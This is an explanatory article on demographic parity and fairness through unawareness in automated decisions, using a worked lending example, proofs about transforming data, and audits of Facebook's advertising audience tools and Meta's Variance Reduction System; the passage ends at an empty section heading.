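# Demographic parity and fairness through unawareness: when changing the data can enforce them

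## The two definitions as statements about independence

Demographic parity and fairness through unawareness are two definitions of non-discrimination for automated decisions, such as those about loans, job interviews or university places. Demographic parity requires that people of every sex, race or other protected group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. Fairness through unawareness requires that the system making the decision not use the protected characteristic as an input. Researchers in educational testing already had similar statistical criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning.

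A developer can try to meet either definition by constraining a model during training or by adjusting its decisions afterwards. Another option is to change the data before anyone trains a model on them, by deleting a column, reweighting or relabelling the records, altering the features, or replacing the real records with artificial ones. This is appealing because the data's owner does the work once, and the people who later train models on the result need no expertise in fairness and don't have to care about it. Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) argue in *DECAF*, a paper on generating fair synthetic data, that users of public data may not notice the bias in them or may not know how to remove it.

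Whether a data owner can keep this promise depends on what each definition requires. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) observe in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* that many fairness definitions amount to requiring one quantity to be statistically independent of another. Stating the definitions this way makes it possible to prove things about them.

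### Notation and a lending example

Let A be the protected attribute, with values 1 and 0 for two groups, and let X be all the other features known about a person. Y is the true label (here, 1 if the person would repay a loan), and Ŷ is the prediction or decision, with 1 for approval. U ⊥ V means that U and V are independent, so knowing V doesn't change the probabilities of U. U ⊥ V | W means that the same holds among people who share a value of W. These probabilities depend on the population, and the population that ultimately matters is the deployment population, the real people about whom the trained model will make decisions.

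Suppose a lender receives 200 applications, 100 from each group, and knows only each applicant's group and whether they live in the north or south of the city. In both groups, 75% of northerners and 25% of southerners repay their loans.

| | Live in the north | Northerners who repay | Live in the south | Southerners who repay | Share of the group that repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 65% |
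| Group 0 | 20 | 15 | 80 | 20 | 35% |

The last column gives the base rates, the share of each group whose true label is positive. Location is a proxy in this example, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute, because guessing an applicant's group from their location would be right 80% of the time. But once the lender knows the location, knowing the group does not improve the forecast of repayment. The most accurate rule, referred to below as the north rule, is therefore to approve applicants in the north and refuse those in the south, which gives the right decision for 150 of the 200 applicants.

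### Demographic parity

A predictor satisfies demographic parity if Ŷ ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no decision this comes down to equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the condition statistical parity and stated it the other way round, requiring the people who receive a given decision to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. The two formulations are equivalent because independence is symmetric.

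The parity gap is the difference between the two approval rates. The north rule approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 0.6. When there are more than two groups, Vologdin and colleagues subtract the lowest rate from the highest. Other authors prefer a ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, and count a value of at least 0.8 as acceptable. This threshold, called the 80 percent rule, comes from the US law on disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules with unequal results. The north rule has a ratio of 0.25. The gap can be small even when the ratio is far below 0.8. For example, approval rates of 5% and 1% give a gap of only 0.04 but a ratio of 0.2. A third measure is mutual information, the amount of information Ŷ gives about A, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. For the north rule it is about 0.28 bits, where a full bit would identify the applicant's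 group.

Demographic parity does not depend on Y. This is useful because true labels are often missing or doubtful, but it also leads to the main objection, which is that perfectly accurate decisions can violate parity. A lender who approved exactly the applicants who would repay would approve 65 people in group 1 and 35 in group 0, a parity gap of 0.3. To close the gap, the lender would have to make wrong decisions about at least 30 of the 200 applicants. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) note that if two groups consume cannabis at different rates, a police force that charged every consumer and nobody else would violate demographic parity, though they find this "hardly discriminatory". They consider the definition better suited to allocating public resources, such as places at state schools, where everyone has the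 same claim and allocation is often by lottery.

The definition also doesn't constrain whom the lender picks within each group. Suppose it approves 50 northerners from group 1 and 50 southerners from group 0. The gap is zero, but 75% of the group 1 borrowers will repay and only 25% of the group 0 borrowers, so group 0 will acquire a bad record because of the lender's own choices. *Classification* describes an employer who does the same thing by selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, perhaps only because the employer lacks experience with the second group. Dwork and colleagues note that a firm might also do this out of malice, dealing with the "wrong" members of a protected group to prove a point.

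### Fairness through unawareness

A predictor satisfies fairness through unawareness if A is not among its inputs. Ritov and colleagues call this functional blindness and write it as f(a, x) = f(a′, x) for all group values a and a′ and every x, where f is the function that turns inputs into decisions. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer leaving gender and ethnicity off the résumé. The definition rules out treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which US law calls disparate treatment.

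Stated like this, unawareness is a fact about a program and involves no probabilities. It does however imply a statement about independence. If Ŷ = f(X), then all applicants with the same features x get the same prediction f(x). A constant is independent of everything, so

Ŷ ⊥ A | X

The conclusion survives if the predictor also tosses coins, as long as the coins have nothing to do with the applicant.

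The converse can fail. Suppose everyone in group 1 lives in the north and everyone in group 0 lives in the south, so that X determines A, and a program looks up A and approves group 1. The program uses only the protected attribute, yet Ŷ ⊥ A | X holds trivially because neither region contains members of both groups to compare. Independence covers only the combinations of A and X that occur in the population, whereas functional blindness also covers those that never occur. If every combination does occur, the difference disappears, because a predictor that treats the groups equally at each x can be rewritten to use X alone without changing anyone's chances.

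This matters because rich data come close to determining A. *Classification* notes that a visit to Pinterest was once slightly more likely to come from a woman than from a man. One correlation of that size is weak evidence of anyone's gender, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify gender with high accuracy. The more detailed the features, the fewer comparable people from different groups remain, and the less one can learn from the condition Ŷ ⊥ A | X about whether a predictor uses A. Van Breugel and colleagues test for such use directly by setting A to 1 and then to 0 while holding every other feature fixed, and measuring how far the prediction moves.

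### Why neither definition implies the other

The north rule satisfies fairness through unawareness, since it uses only the address, but it leaves a parity gap of 0.6. Suppose a lender instead approves half of each group. In group 1, it approves 50 of the 80 northerners, chosen by lot. In group 0, it approves all 20 northerners and 30 of the 80 southerners, also chosen by lot. This equal-rates rule has no parity gap, but it has to use A, because applicants with the same address have different chances of approval depending on their group. A northerner's chance is 62.5% in group 1 and 100% in group 0, while a southerner's is zero in group 1 and 37.5% in group 0. The equal-rates rule is also less accurate, with an expected 120 correct decisions compared with 150 for the north rule, and no other rule with a zero gap does better in this example.

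Demographic parity is an additional requirement for predictors that already leave out A, but in general it is a different requirement from unawareness, and a lender may have to start using A to meet it. Ranking the two definitions by strictness, as authors often do, is therefore misleading. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025), for instance, introduces statistical parity as a "stricter" notion than unawareness.

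The two definitions are compatible, since a lottery satisfies both, but in the lending example only a lottery does. A rule that uses only the address, and approves northerners with probability n and southerners with probability s, has a parity gap of 0.6 × |n − s|, which is zero only if n = s.

### Conditional parity

Both definitions belong to a larger family. Choose a set R of explanatory features, those on which a decision may legitimately depend, and require that

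Ŷ ⊥ A | R

This is conditional parity, also known as conditional statistical parity or conditional fairness. It reduces to demographic parity when R is empty, and to the condition that fairness through unawareness implies, Ŷ ⊥ A | X, when R is all of X. van Breugel and colleagues describe the family as a generalization of both definitions. This is right as long as Ŷ ⊥ A | X is not taken to imply unawareness, since a predictor can satisfy it and still take A as an input. They also work out what each definition requires of a causal graph.

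The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, which Ritov and colleagues discuss. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, there was a small bias in favour of women, who tended to apply to more competitive departments. Demographic parity therefore fails by nine percentage points, but conditioning on department reverses the direction of the disparity. The case also shows that the definitions in this family cannot be ranked from weak to strong. Equal admission rates for men and women in every department do not guarantee equal rates overall, and overall rates can be equal because differences within departments cancel out.

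Vologdin and colleagues measure a violation by computing the parity gap for each value of R and averaging the gaps, weighted by how common each value is. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records with an income label, one of their criteria is that income should not depend on sex among people who work the same number of hours. In the lending example, if R is location, the north rule has a conditional gap of zero. The equal-rates rule has a conditional gap of 0.375, because the groups' chances differ by 37.5 percentage points in both the north and the south.

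What conditional parity requires depends on the choice of R. For decades US insurers have charged drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods higher premiums, and have justified this by a higher risk of accidents there. Consumer advocates suspect that this is a way round the ban on discriminatory pricing. Ritov and colleagues point out that conditional parity is vacuous if R includes the postcode and the postcode is a good proxy for race, because putting a feature into R permits decisions based on it. An employer could likewise demand more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it, and then show equal hiring rates at each level of education. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) concludes that the definition lets decision makers game the system, and recommends that domain experts or legal officers choose the explanatory features. They are better placed to make the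 choice, but it remains as difficult, since no statistical test can determine which differences between people are legitimate grounds for a decision.

### Predictions from independent features

One short proof lies behind the claim that changing the data can enforce demographic parity. Let T be the transformed features, whatever the method that produced them, and suppose that T ⊥ A. Let Ŷ = f(T) be any prediction computed from T alone. For a possible prediction y, let S be the set of values of T that f turns into y. Then for every group a,

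P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(T ∈ S | A = a) = P(T ∈ S) = P(Ŷ = y)

The first and last steps restate what f does, and the middle step uses the independence of T and A. The probability of each prediction is therefore the same in every group, so Ŷ ⊥ A. If the predictor also uses random numbers that are independent of the pair (T, A), we can include them in T and the same argument holds. Applying the argument within each value of R shows that T ⊥ A | R implies Ŷ ⊥ A | R.

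The proof holds for any f, such as a decision tree or a neural network, even if its designer was malicious or had never heard of demographic parity. *Classification* derives the result from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that no computation on T can reveal more about A than T already does.

The principle also has a quantitative form, for features that are only roughly independent of A. The largest parity gap that any yes-or-no predictor can produce from T is

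½ Σ |P(T = t | A = 1) − P(T = t | A = 0)|

with the sum running over all values t. This is the statistical distance, or total variation, between the two groups' features. For location it equals ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The north rule, which a lender would adopt purely for its accuracy, therefore has the largest gap that a rule based on the address can have. Malice could not do worse.

The condition T ⊥ A applies to the features jointly, so it can fail even when each feature is independent of A. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, construct a population of eight people, four in each group, with two yes-or-no features. Each feature is "yes" for half of each group, so on its own it reveals nothing about group membership. But in one group the two answers always agree, and in the other they always differ. A rule that approves people whose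 answers agree therefore approves everyone in one group and no one in the other, a parity gap of 1. The paper uses the example for another fairness definition, equalized odds, but it works equally well for this one. A data owner who checks the columns one at a time for correlation with A will miss such a case.

The prediction must also come from T alone. If a lender has a score that is independent of A but sets a different cut-off for each group, its decisions will depend on A.

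Finally, T must be independent of A among the people to whom the lender will apply the model. Suppose a data owner randomly shuffles column A before publishing the lending records. Location is then independent of A in the published table, so every predictor based on location satisfies demographic parity there. But location still depends on A among real applicants, and the north rule, trained on the shuffled table, would approve 80% of one group and 20% of the other. van Breugel and colleagues point out that randomizing or removing A makes any dataset fair with respect to itself, so their definition always specifies the population on which fairness is measured.

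*CAFP* (2026) proposes averaging a finished model's predictions over the values of A, so that the result depends only on X. The paper proves that the averaged prediction is independent of A if X is, and calls this assumption mild. But by the argument above, if X is independent of A, so is any prediction that uses only X, even without averaging. When X is not independent of A, averaging can widen the parity gap. For example, averaging the equal-rates rule gives northerners of both groups an 81.25% chance of approval and southerners an 18.75% chance. The rule no longer uses A directly, but its parity gap rises from zero to 0.375.

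### Every predictor, or only the most accurate one

When T ⊥ A, the guarantee covers every predictor computable from T. Lechner and colleagues call this adversarial fairness because it protects even against a user who wants to discriminate. They also describe a weaker property, accuracy-driven fairness, which requires fairness only of the predictors with the smallest possible error. This protects against a user who cares solely about accuracy.

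Most people who train models are presumably closer to the second description than to the first, so the weaker guarantee is worth having. It can also hold where the stronger one fails. Suppose the lending records also have a column for steady employment, and half of the applicants in each group and each part of the city have a steady job. The data owner then rewrites the repayment labels so that, in the published data, they depend only on the job. The most accurate predictor approves the applicants with steady jobs, who make up half of each group. But the table still includes location, so a lender could approve the applicants from the north instead.

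van Breugel and colleagues define the fairness of a synthetic dataset in this weaker sense: the optimal predictor trained on the synthetic data must satisfy the chosen definition when applied to the real population. They defend this as suitable for publishing data to users whom one does not trust to consider anything but performance. The weak spot is the word "optimal". A user finds the optimal predictor only with a flexible enough model and a large enough sample, as they acknowledge, and a bank that fits a simple model to a few thousand records may end up with something else, about which the guarantee is silent. Ties are a problem too. If the published labels were pure noise, every predictor would be equally accurate, the north rule included. Lechner and colleagues deal with this by requiring that all the predictors with the smallest error be fair, and they too warn that a user with only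 a sample may not arrive at one of them.

The two guarantees also respond differently when the data owner deletes a column. The original lending example is enough to show it:

| Columns the lender can use | Accuracy of the best rule | Parity gap of the best rule | Largest gap any rule can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and A | 75% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Location only | 75% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A only | 65% | 1 | 1 |
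| Neither | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Deleting a column from the data can never raise the figure in the table's last column, because it only takes options away from the user. But it can raise the gap of the best rule. If A stays in the data and the owner deletes location, the lender's best remaining rule is to approve group 1 and refuse group 0, and the gap rises from 0.6 to 1. Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds. If a feature meets weak conditions, deleting it makes the most accurate predictor fairer in some circumstances and less fair in others. One therefore cannot tell whether a column is harmful by looking at that column alone.

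### Definitions that depend on the true label

Neither demographic parity nor fairness through unawareness uses Y, so Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, lists them among the measures that need no labelled data. Two other well-known definitions compare predictions with true labels. Equalized odds requires Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which means that among people who would repay, each group must have the same approval rate, and likewise among people who would not. Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing in every group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group.

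Making T independent of A does not secure equalized odds, and as a rule it prevents it. Suppose that a predictor approves a share t of those who would repay and a share u of those who would not, the same in both groups, as equalized odds demands. If a group has base rate p, its overall approval rate is u + (t − u)p, and the parity gap is therefore

|t − u| × |p₁ − p₀|

with p₁ and p₀ for the two base rates. This is zero only if the base rates agree or if t = u, and in the latter case the decision is unrelated to repayment. Every predictor from T has a gap of zero. With base rates of 65% and 35%, then, no predictor from T that is any use can satisfy equalized odds.

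Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion and include a hypothetical mortgage lender for whom both definitions hold. In their example, a third of 6,000 experienced workers and a tenth of 2,000 young workers repay on time. The lender's model selects 30% of each group, but also 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not, so it does no better than choosing at random. They recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on statistical parity.

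A data owner who wants equalized odds can aim for T ⊥ A | Y instead. The proof above then applies within each value of Y, so every predictor from T satisfies equalized odds. But Y is the label for one particular task. The owner needs it when designing the transformation, and the guarantee no longer holds if a later user wants to predict something else. The guarantee of demographic parity doesn't depend on the label, so it holds for any task on the same population.

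Transforming the data cannot guarantee calibration for every predictor. Calibration by group implies that Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, and for a yes-or-no decision this means that approved applicants must repay at the same rate in each group. A particular rule may achieve this. The north rule does, since 75% of the people it approves in each group repay. But Lechner and colleagues observe that the user can ignore any dataset, however transformed, and approve everybody. The approved applicants are then all the applicants, of whom 65% repay in group 1 and 35% in group 0.

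## Deleting the protected attribute: Facebook's advertising audiences

The simplest data transformation is to delete column A, which ensures that every downstream predictor satisfies fairness through unawareness. Researchers usually cite *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a 2016 paper by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors, for this definition. Process fairness concerns how an organisation reaches its decisions rather than who benefits from them.

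Whether deletion also brings demographic parity depends on what the other columns reveal about A. Outsiders can rarely check this in a commercial system, because they would need to compare its outputs with and without the attribute. Facebook's advertising platform is an exception because a 2019 legal settlement led the company to offer two versions of the same tool, one without sex, age and several other inputs. Anyone willing to pay for advertisements could compare them.

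### The 2019 settlement

An advertiser on Facebook can upload a list of its customers or employees, known as the source audience, instead of describing the people it wants to reach. A tool called Lookalike Audiences then finds other users who resemble the people on the list. The advertiser chooses a country and a size for the new audience, from 1% to 10% of the population. If most of the people on the list are men, the tool may select mostly men, even though the advertiser never asked for that.

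In March 2018 the US National Fair Housing Alliance and other organisations sued Facebook, alleging that landlords and estate agents could use its tools to keep housing advertisements from members of protected groups. The parties settled a year later. Facebook agreed that, for housing, job and credit advertisements, its lookalike tool would stop using eight profile fields: age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" and postcode. The tool could still use country, region, profession and field of study. Facebook named the modified version Special Ad Audiences and said it matched people by their online behaviour and activity.

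The settlement therefore removed proxies, namely postcode and school, as well as protected attributes. Race is not among the eight fields, so for race the settlement removed only proxies.

### The audit

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Special Ad audiences were less skewed than Lookalike audiences. They used public voter records from New York and North Carolina to build source audiences whose make-up they knew. To study sex, they compiled seven lists of 10,000 New York voters each, ranging from no men to only men. They turned each list into a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each covering 1% of the US population. They then showed both audiences the same neutral advertisement for Google's search engine and used Facebook's statistics to see who had received it.

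When the source list contained only men, over 99% of the people who saw the advertisement through Lookalike Audiences were men. Through Special Ad Audiences, the figure was over 95%. When the list contained only women, the shares of women were 96.1% and 91.2% respectively, although elsewhere in the paper the first figure is over 97%. The results for age were similar. From a list of voters aged 18 to 24, both tools reached people with an average age of 21.9. The tools differed most for voters aged 65 and over, where removing the profile fields lowered the average age of the people reached by up to six years.

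Some of the skew had another cause, since a list with equal numbers of men and women produced a Lookalike audience in which about 70% of the viewers were men. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest that competition between advertisers, or the way Facebook delivers advertisements, may explain this. Either would affect both tools equally, so the comparison between the tools is more informative than either figure alone.

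To relate these shares to demographic parity, suppose that half of all users are men and that the viewers are representative of the audience. If 95% of an audience are men, a man is 19 times as likely as a woman to be in it. Since the audience covers only 1% of the population, it contains 1.9% of the men and 0.1% of the women, a parity gap of only 0.018. For such a selective tool, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a better measure than the gap. Deleting the protected attribute raised this ratio from about 0.01 to about 0.05, still far below the 80 percent rule's threshold of 0.8.

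Race required a different method because Facebook does not report the race of people who see an advertisement. The researchers made source lists, each with either 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters from North Carolina. They then took two much larger lists, one of Black voters and one of white voters, and measured what percentage of each was in each resulting audience. These percentages are selection rates, and the difference between them is a parity gap. The researchers used the same method for registered Democrats and Republicans.

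| Source list | Rates with Lookalike Audiences | Gap | Rates with Special Ad Audiences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black 61.0%, white 16.0% | 0.45 | Black 62.3%, white 12.3% | 0.50 |
| White voters | white 42.0%, Black 16.9% | 0.25 | white 35.8%, Black 10.4% | 0.25 |
| Democrats | Democrats 51.6%, Republicans 31.8% | 0.20 | Democrats 42.2%, Republicans 25.8% | 0.16 |
| Republicans | Republicans 50.0%, Democrats 28.1% | 0.22 | Republicans 47.0%, Democrats 25.0% | 0.22 |

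Removing the profile fields narrowed one gap, widened another and left two almost unchanged. When the researchers repeated the race test with other random source lists, they found no significant difference between the tools for white lists, but the new tool was slightly more skewed for Black lists. The researchers call the evidence on race suggestive because these rates describe only North Carolina voters, and most members of the audiences probably live elsewhere. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* also found racial bias in both tools, and the bias was stronger when the people on the source list had racially stereotypical names or postcodes.

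Purely male or purely Black source lists are extreme cases. Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested a more realistic one, acting as an employer who wants to recruit people similar to its current staff. They chose Facebook as the employer because its employees had e-mail addresses ending in @fb.com. They generated 12 million possible addresses, of which Facebook matched 11,000 to users, and made a comparison list of 11,000 users from random phone numbers. They then created a Special Ad audience from each list and showed both audiences the same generic job advertisement. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advertisement in the audience based on Facebook employees, compared with 54% in the audience based on the random list. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, so the viewers were considerably more male than the workforce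 they were meant to resemble. This was a single experiment with one employer, and the researchers do not claim that others would see an effect of the same size.

They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly. Facebook had promised to remove certain inputs, and the skew came from the remaining inputs.

They found a second source of skew, which no change to the audience tool could have removed. Facebook shows an advertisement to only some members of the chosen audience, and selects them partly by predicting who will find it relevant. The researchers ran three job advertisements to the same Special Ad audience, which was made from random users. Men made up 54% of the viewers of a generic advertisement, 66% for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% for jobs in supermarkets. As an interim measure, they recommended switching off both the lookalike tools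 and this optimisation for housing, job and credit advertisements.

### The 2022 settlement and the Variance Reduction System

On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, claiming that the lookalike tools and the delivery system both relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. No court ruled on these allegations. In its announcement, the department also described Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences as one tool under two names, so one cannot infer from the announcement that Special Ad Audiences, the version without the eight fields, used protected attributes directly.

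Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing advertisements by the end of 2022. It also agreed to build a new system to reduce disparities in who sees these advertisements. The new settlement set targets for reducing those disparities, whereas the 2019 settlement had restricted the inputs of one tool.

Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System. It compares two sets of people. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience consists of those who have seen the advertisement in question. For each group g, let e(g) be its share of all advertisement views by the eligible audience in those 30 days, and d(g) its share of the views of this advertisement. Meta then defines

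variance = ½ Σ |e(g) − d(g)|

with the sum running over the groups. The name is confusing, because this is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the total variation formula used above for the largest possible parity gap, here applied to the make-up of two audiences. A value of zero means that the views of an advertisement have the same demographic make-up as the eligible audience's views in general. Dwork and colleagues stated demographic parity in almost the same way, except that they counted people.

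The system works through the auctions in which advertisements compete for a user's attention, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes. Meta scores each advertisement by multiplying its bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adding a measure of the advertisement's quality. Once a housing advertisement is running, the system regularly measures its variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to bring the two audiences closer together. The module that adjusts the bids receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race.

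But to measure the variance, Meta must know the viewers' sex and race at least roughly. It relies on users' stated sex and estimates race from surname and postcode. Postcode was one of the fields the 2019 settlement had removed from the lookalike tool. So reducing the disparities required Meta to use information that a policy of unawareness would discard.

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance must stay within 10% or 5%. They chose Guidehouse, a consulting firm, to verify compliance. The targets rose in stages. For advertisements with more than 1,000 views, the first report by Guidehouse applied a target of 82.6% for sex at the 10% limit, which later increased to 91.7%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta met all the final targets from May to August 2024:

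| Variance limit | Target, 300 views or more | Achieved | Target, more than 1,000 views | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These limits are looser than they may appear. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, a variance of 10% allows 60% of the views to go to men and 40% to women. The ratio of the two rates is then 0.67, which would fail the 80 percent rule. A variance of 5% allows a split of 55% to 45%, and the resulting ratio of 0.82 would pass.

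The verification is also limited because Guidehouse recalculated the figures from aggregated data that Meta supplied, and Meta pays for the review. Imana and colleagues therefore tested the system from outside, using six advertisements for products and services such as golf, hair care and university courses. They ran two identical copies of each advertisement on similar audiences and declared one copy to be about housing, which switches the system on. They tested each advertisement three times for sex and three times for race, which gave 36 pairs.

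Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 relevant pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the system. Meta does not publish the make-up of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average result of the advertisements with the system switched on. This favours the system somewhat, since it compares those advertisements with their own average.

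With Meta's system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair care advertisement, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but fewer people in each group saw the advertisement. The researchers also tested an alternative that splits an advertisement's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system.

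Imana and colleagues point out two loopholes in the targets. The first is that variance is based on views rather than people. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as shown equally to men and women. The second is that every advertisement counts the same, whatever its size. The target for race at the 10% limit allows 19% of larger advertisements to exceed that limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. They did not show that Meta exploits either loophole.

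The settlement binds Meta only for housing advertisements, but Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to US job and credit advertisements later that year. The system seems to have a weaker effect on those advertisements. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair care advertisement to be about housing, 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it to be about jobs or credit, and 60% to 65% when they made no declaration.

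The latest compliance report listed on the Justice Department's web page about the case covers May to August 2024, and Guidehouse updated it that December. Under the agreement, court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

### How proxies bring a deleted attribute back

The audit's results are what one would expect when the remaining features predict A well, and the lending example can be extended to show why. Suppose the lender's staff have given past applicants scores that follow the formula

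score = 0.2 + 0.4 × north + 0.2 × A

where "north" is 1 for applicants who live in the north and 0 for the others. Unlike the repayment rates in the original example, these scores favour group 1 even among neighbours, by 0.2. As before, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the north. A model trained on all the columns reproduces the formula, and the average score is 0.72 in group 1 and 0.28 in group 0, a difference of 0.44.

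Now the lender deletes A and trains the model again. The most accurate forecast from location alone is the average past score in each part of the city. In the north, 80% of the applicants belong to group 1 and have a score of 0.8, and the other 20% have a score of 0.6, so the average is 0.76. In the south, the same calculation gives 0.24. The new formula is

score = 0.24 + 0.52 × north

Although living in the north is worth no more than before, the weight on location has risen from 0.4 to 0.52 because location now partly serves as a proxy for the missing attribute. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The difference between the groups' average scores falls only from 0.44 to 0.312.

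Deleting the protected attribute also raises some people's scores and lowers others'. A southerner from group 1 drops from 0.4 to 0.24, because most southerners belong to group 0, which scores lower. A northerner from group 0 rises from 0.6 to 0.76, because most northerners belong to group 1, which scores higher. A southerner from group 0, who had the lowest score before the deletion, gains only 0.04.

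The result can be generalised. Suppose that past scores equal g(X) + cA, where g is any function of the other features and c is the direct advantage of group 1. Let p(X) be the probability that someone with features X belongs to group 1. After deletion, the best predictor is g(X) + c·p(X), so the estimated probability of membership takes the place of membership itself. The difference between the groups' average predictions is then

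(difference in average g) + c × R²

where R² is the share of the variation in A that the other features explain. In the example, R² is 0.36, and the formula gives 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.312.

If the other features contain no information about A, R² is zero and the direct advantage disappears. The average of g is also the same in both groups, so no difference remains. If the features identify A perfectly, R² is 1 and deleting A changes nothing. In the audit, the share of men fell only from 99% to 95%, which suggests that Facebook's behavioural data come close to identifying sex perfectly.

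Deleting the protected attribute therefore always achieves fairness through unawareness, but it guarantees demographic parity only if no remaining feature or combination of features is a proxy for the attribute. If proxies remain, a predictor may still have a parity gap of zero, as a lottery does, but the data do not guarantee it.

Deletion can even widen the difference between groups. If the staff had given group 0 a bonus of 0.24 to offset the effect of location, the groups' average scores would be equal. Deleting A and retraining would then remove most of the bonus and create a difference of about 0.15.

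Remaining proxies are hard to rule out because they need not look like information about A. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes an attempt to find devout Muslims among New York's taxi drivers using anonymised trip records, which had no column for religion. A search for drivers who were regularly inactive at the five daily prayer times found four who might fit the pattern. Nobody would have thought to delete the trip times to hide the drivers' religion.

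### Training with the attribute and then fixing its value

One remedy for location absorbing the effect of A is to keep A in the data during training. The model then correctly assigns a weight of 0.4 to location and 0.2 to A. The lender scores all new applicants using the same value of A, whatever their group. With a value of 0.5, halfway between the groups, the formula becomes 0.3 + 0.4 × north.

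| Applicant | A used as an input | A deleted, model retrained | A used in training, then fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, north | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Group 1, south | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Group 0, north | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Group 0, south | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Difference between group averages | 0.44 | 0.312 | 0.24 |

The final model satisfies fairness through unawareness, because a new applicant's group has no influence on the score. It does not satisfy demographic parity. A difference of 0.24 remains because location affects the score and a larger share of group 1 lives in the north. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on whether location is a legitimate reason for a higher score, a question that conditional parity also leaves open.

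Insurers have a particular interest in this method, since they often have to set prices without regard to characteristics that do affect the cost of claims. Lim, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance*, trace it to work by Lindholm and colleagues from 2022 on what they called the discrimination-free premium. Let Y now be the cost of a customer's claims. The expected cost given only the permitted features is

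E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | X = x, A = a] × P(A = a | X = x)

with the sum running over the groups a. An insurer who deletes A and retrains is estimating the left-hand side. The right-hand side shows where the attribute comes back in, namely through the last factor, the probability that a customer with features x belongs to group a. Lindholm and colleagues replace this factor with fixed probabilities that are the same for every customer. The insurer first fits a model that includes A, then averages its predictions for each customer over the groups, using the fixed probabilities. Entering one value of A for everyone is the simplest case, in which a single group has probability 1.

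In the example, the value at which A is fixed changes the average score but not the difference between the groups. The average was originally 0.5, and it becomes 0.4 with A fixed at 0 or 0.6 with A fixed at 1. This matters to an insurer, whose premiums must cover its claims. In models where the effect of A varies with the other features, the choice of value can also change the difference between groups.

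Lim and colleagues extend such methods to products like long-term care insurance, where the price depends on several predicted rates rather than a single prediction: the rates at which people become disabled, recover and die. They turn the estimation of these rates into a set of ordinary regressions, so an insurer can apply the adjustment to each one. They argue that fairness matters more for these policies because customers may pay an unfair premium for decades.

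The method needs the protected attribute A in the training data, and enough people from each group with comparable features to separate the effect of A from the effects of its proxies. It also relies on the person who trains the model to apply it. If a data owner deletes A before publishing a dataset, downstream users cannot use the method, even if they want to reduce discrimination.

### Deletion in income data and hiring

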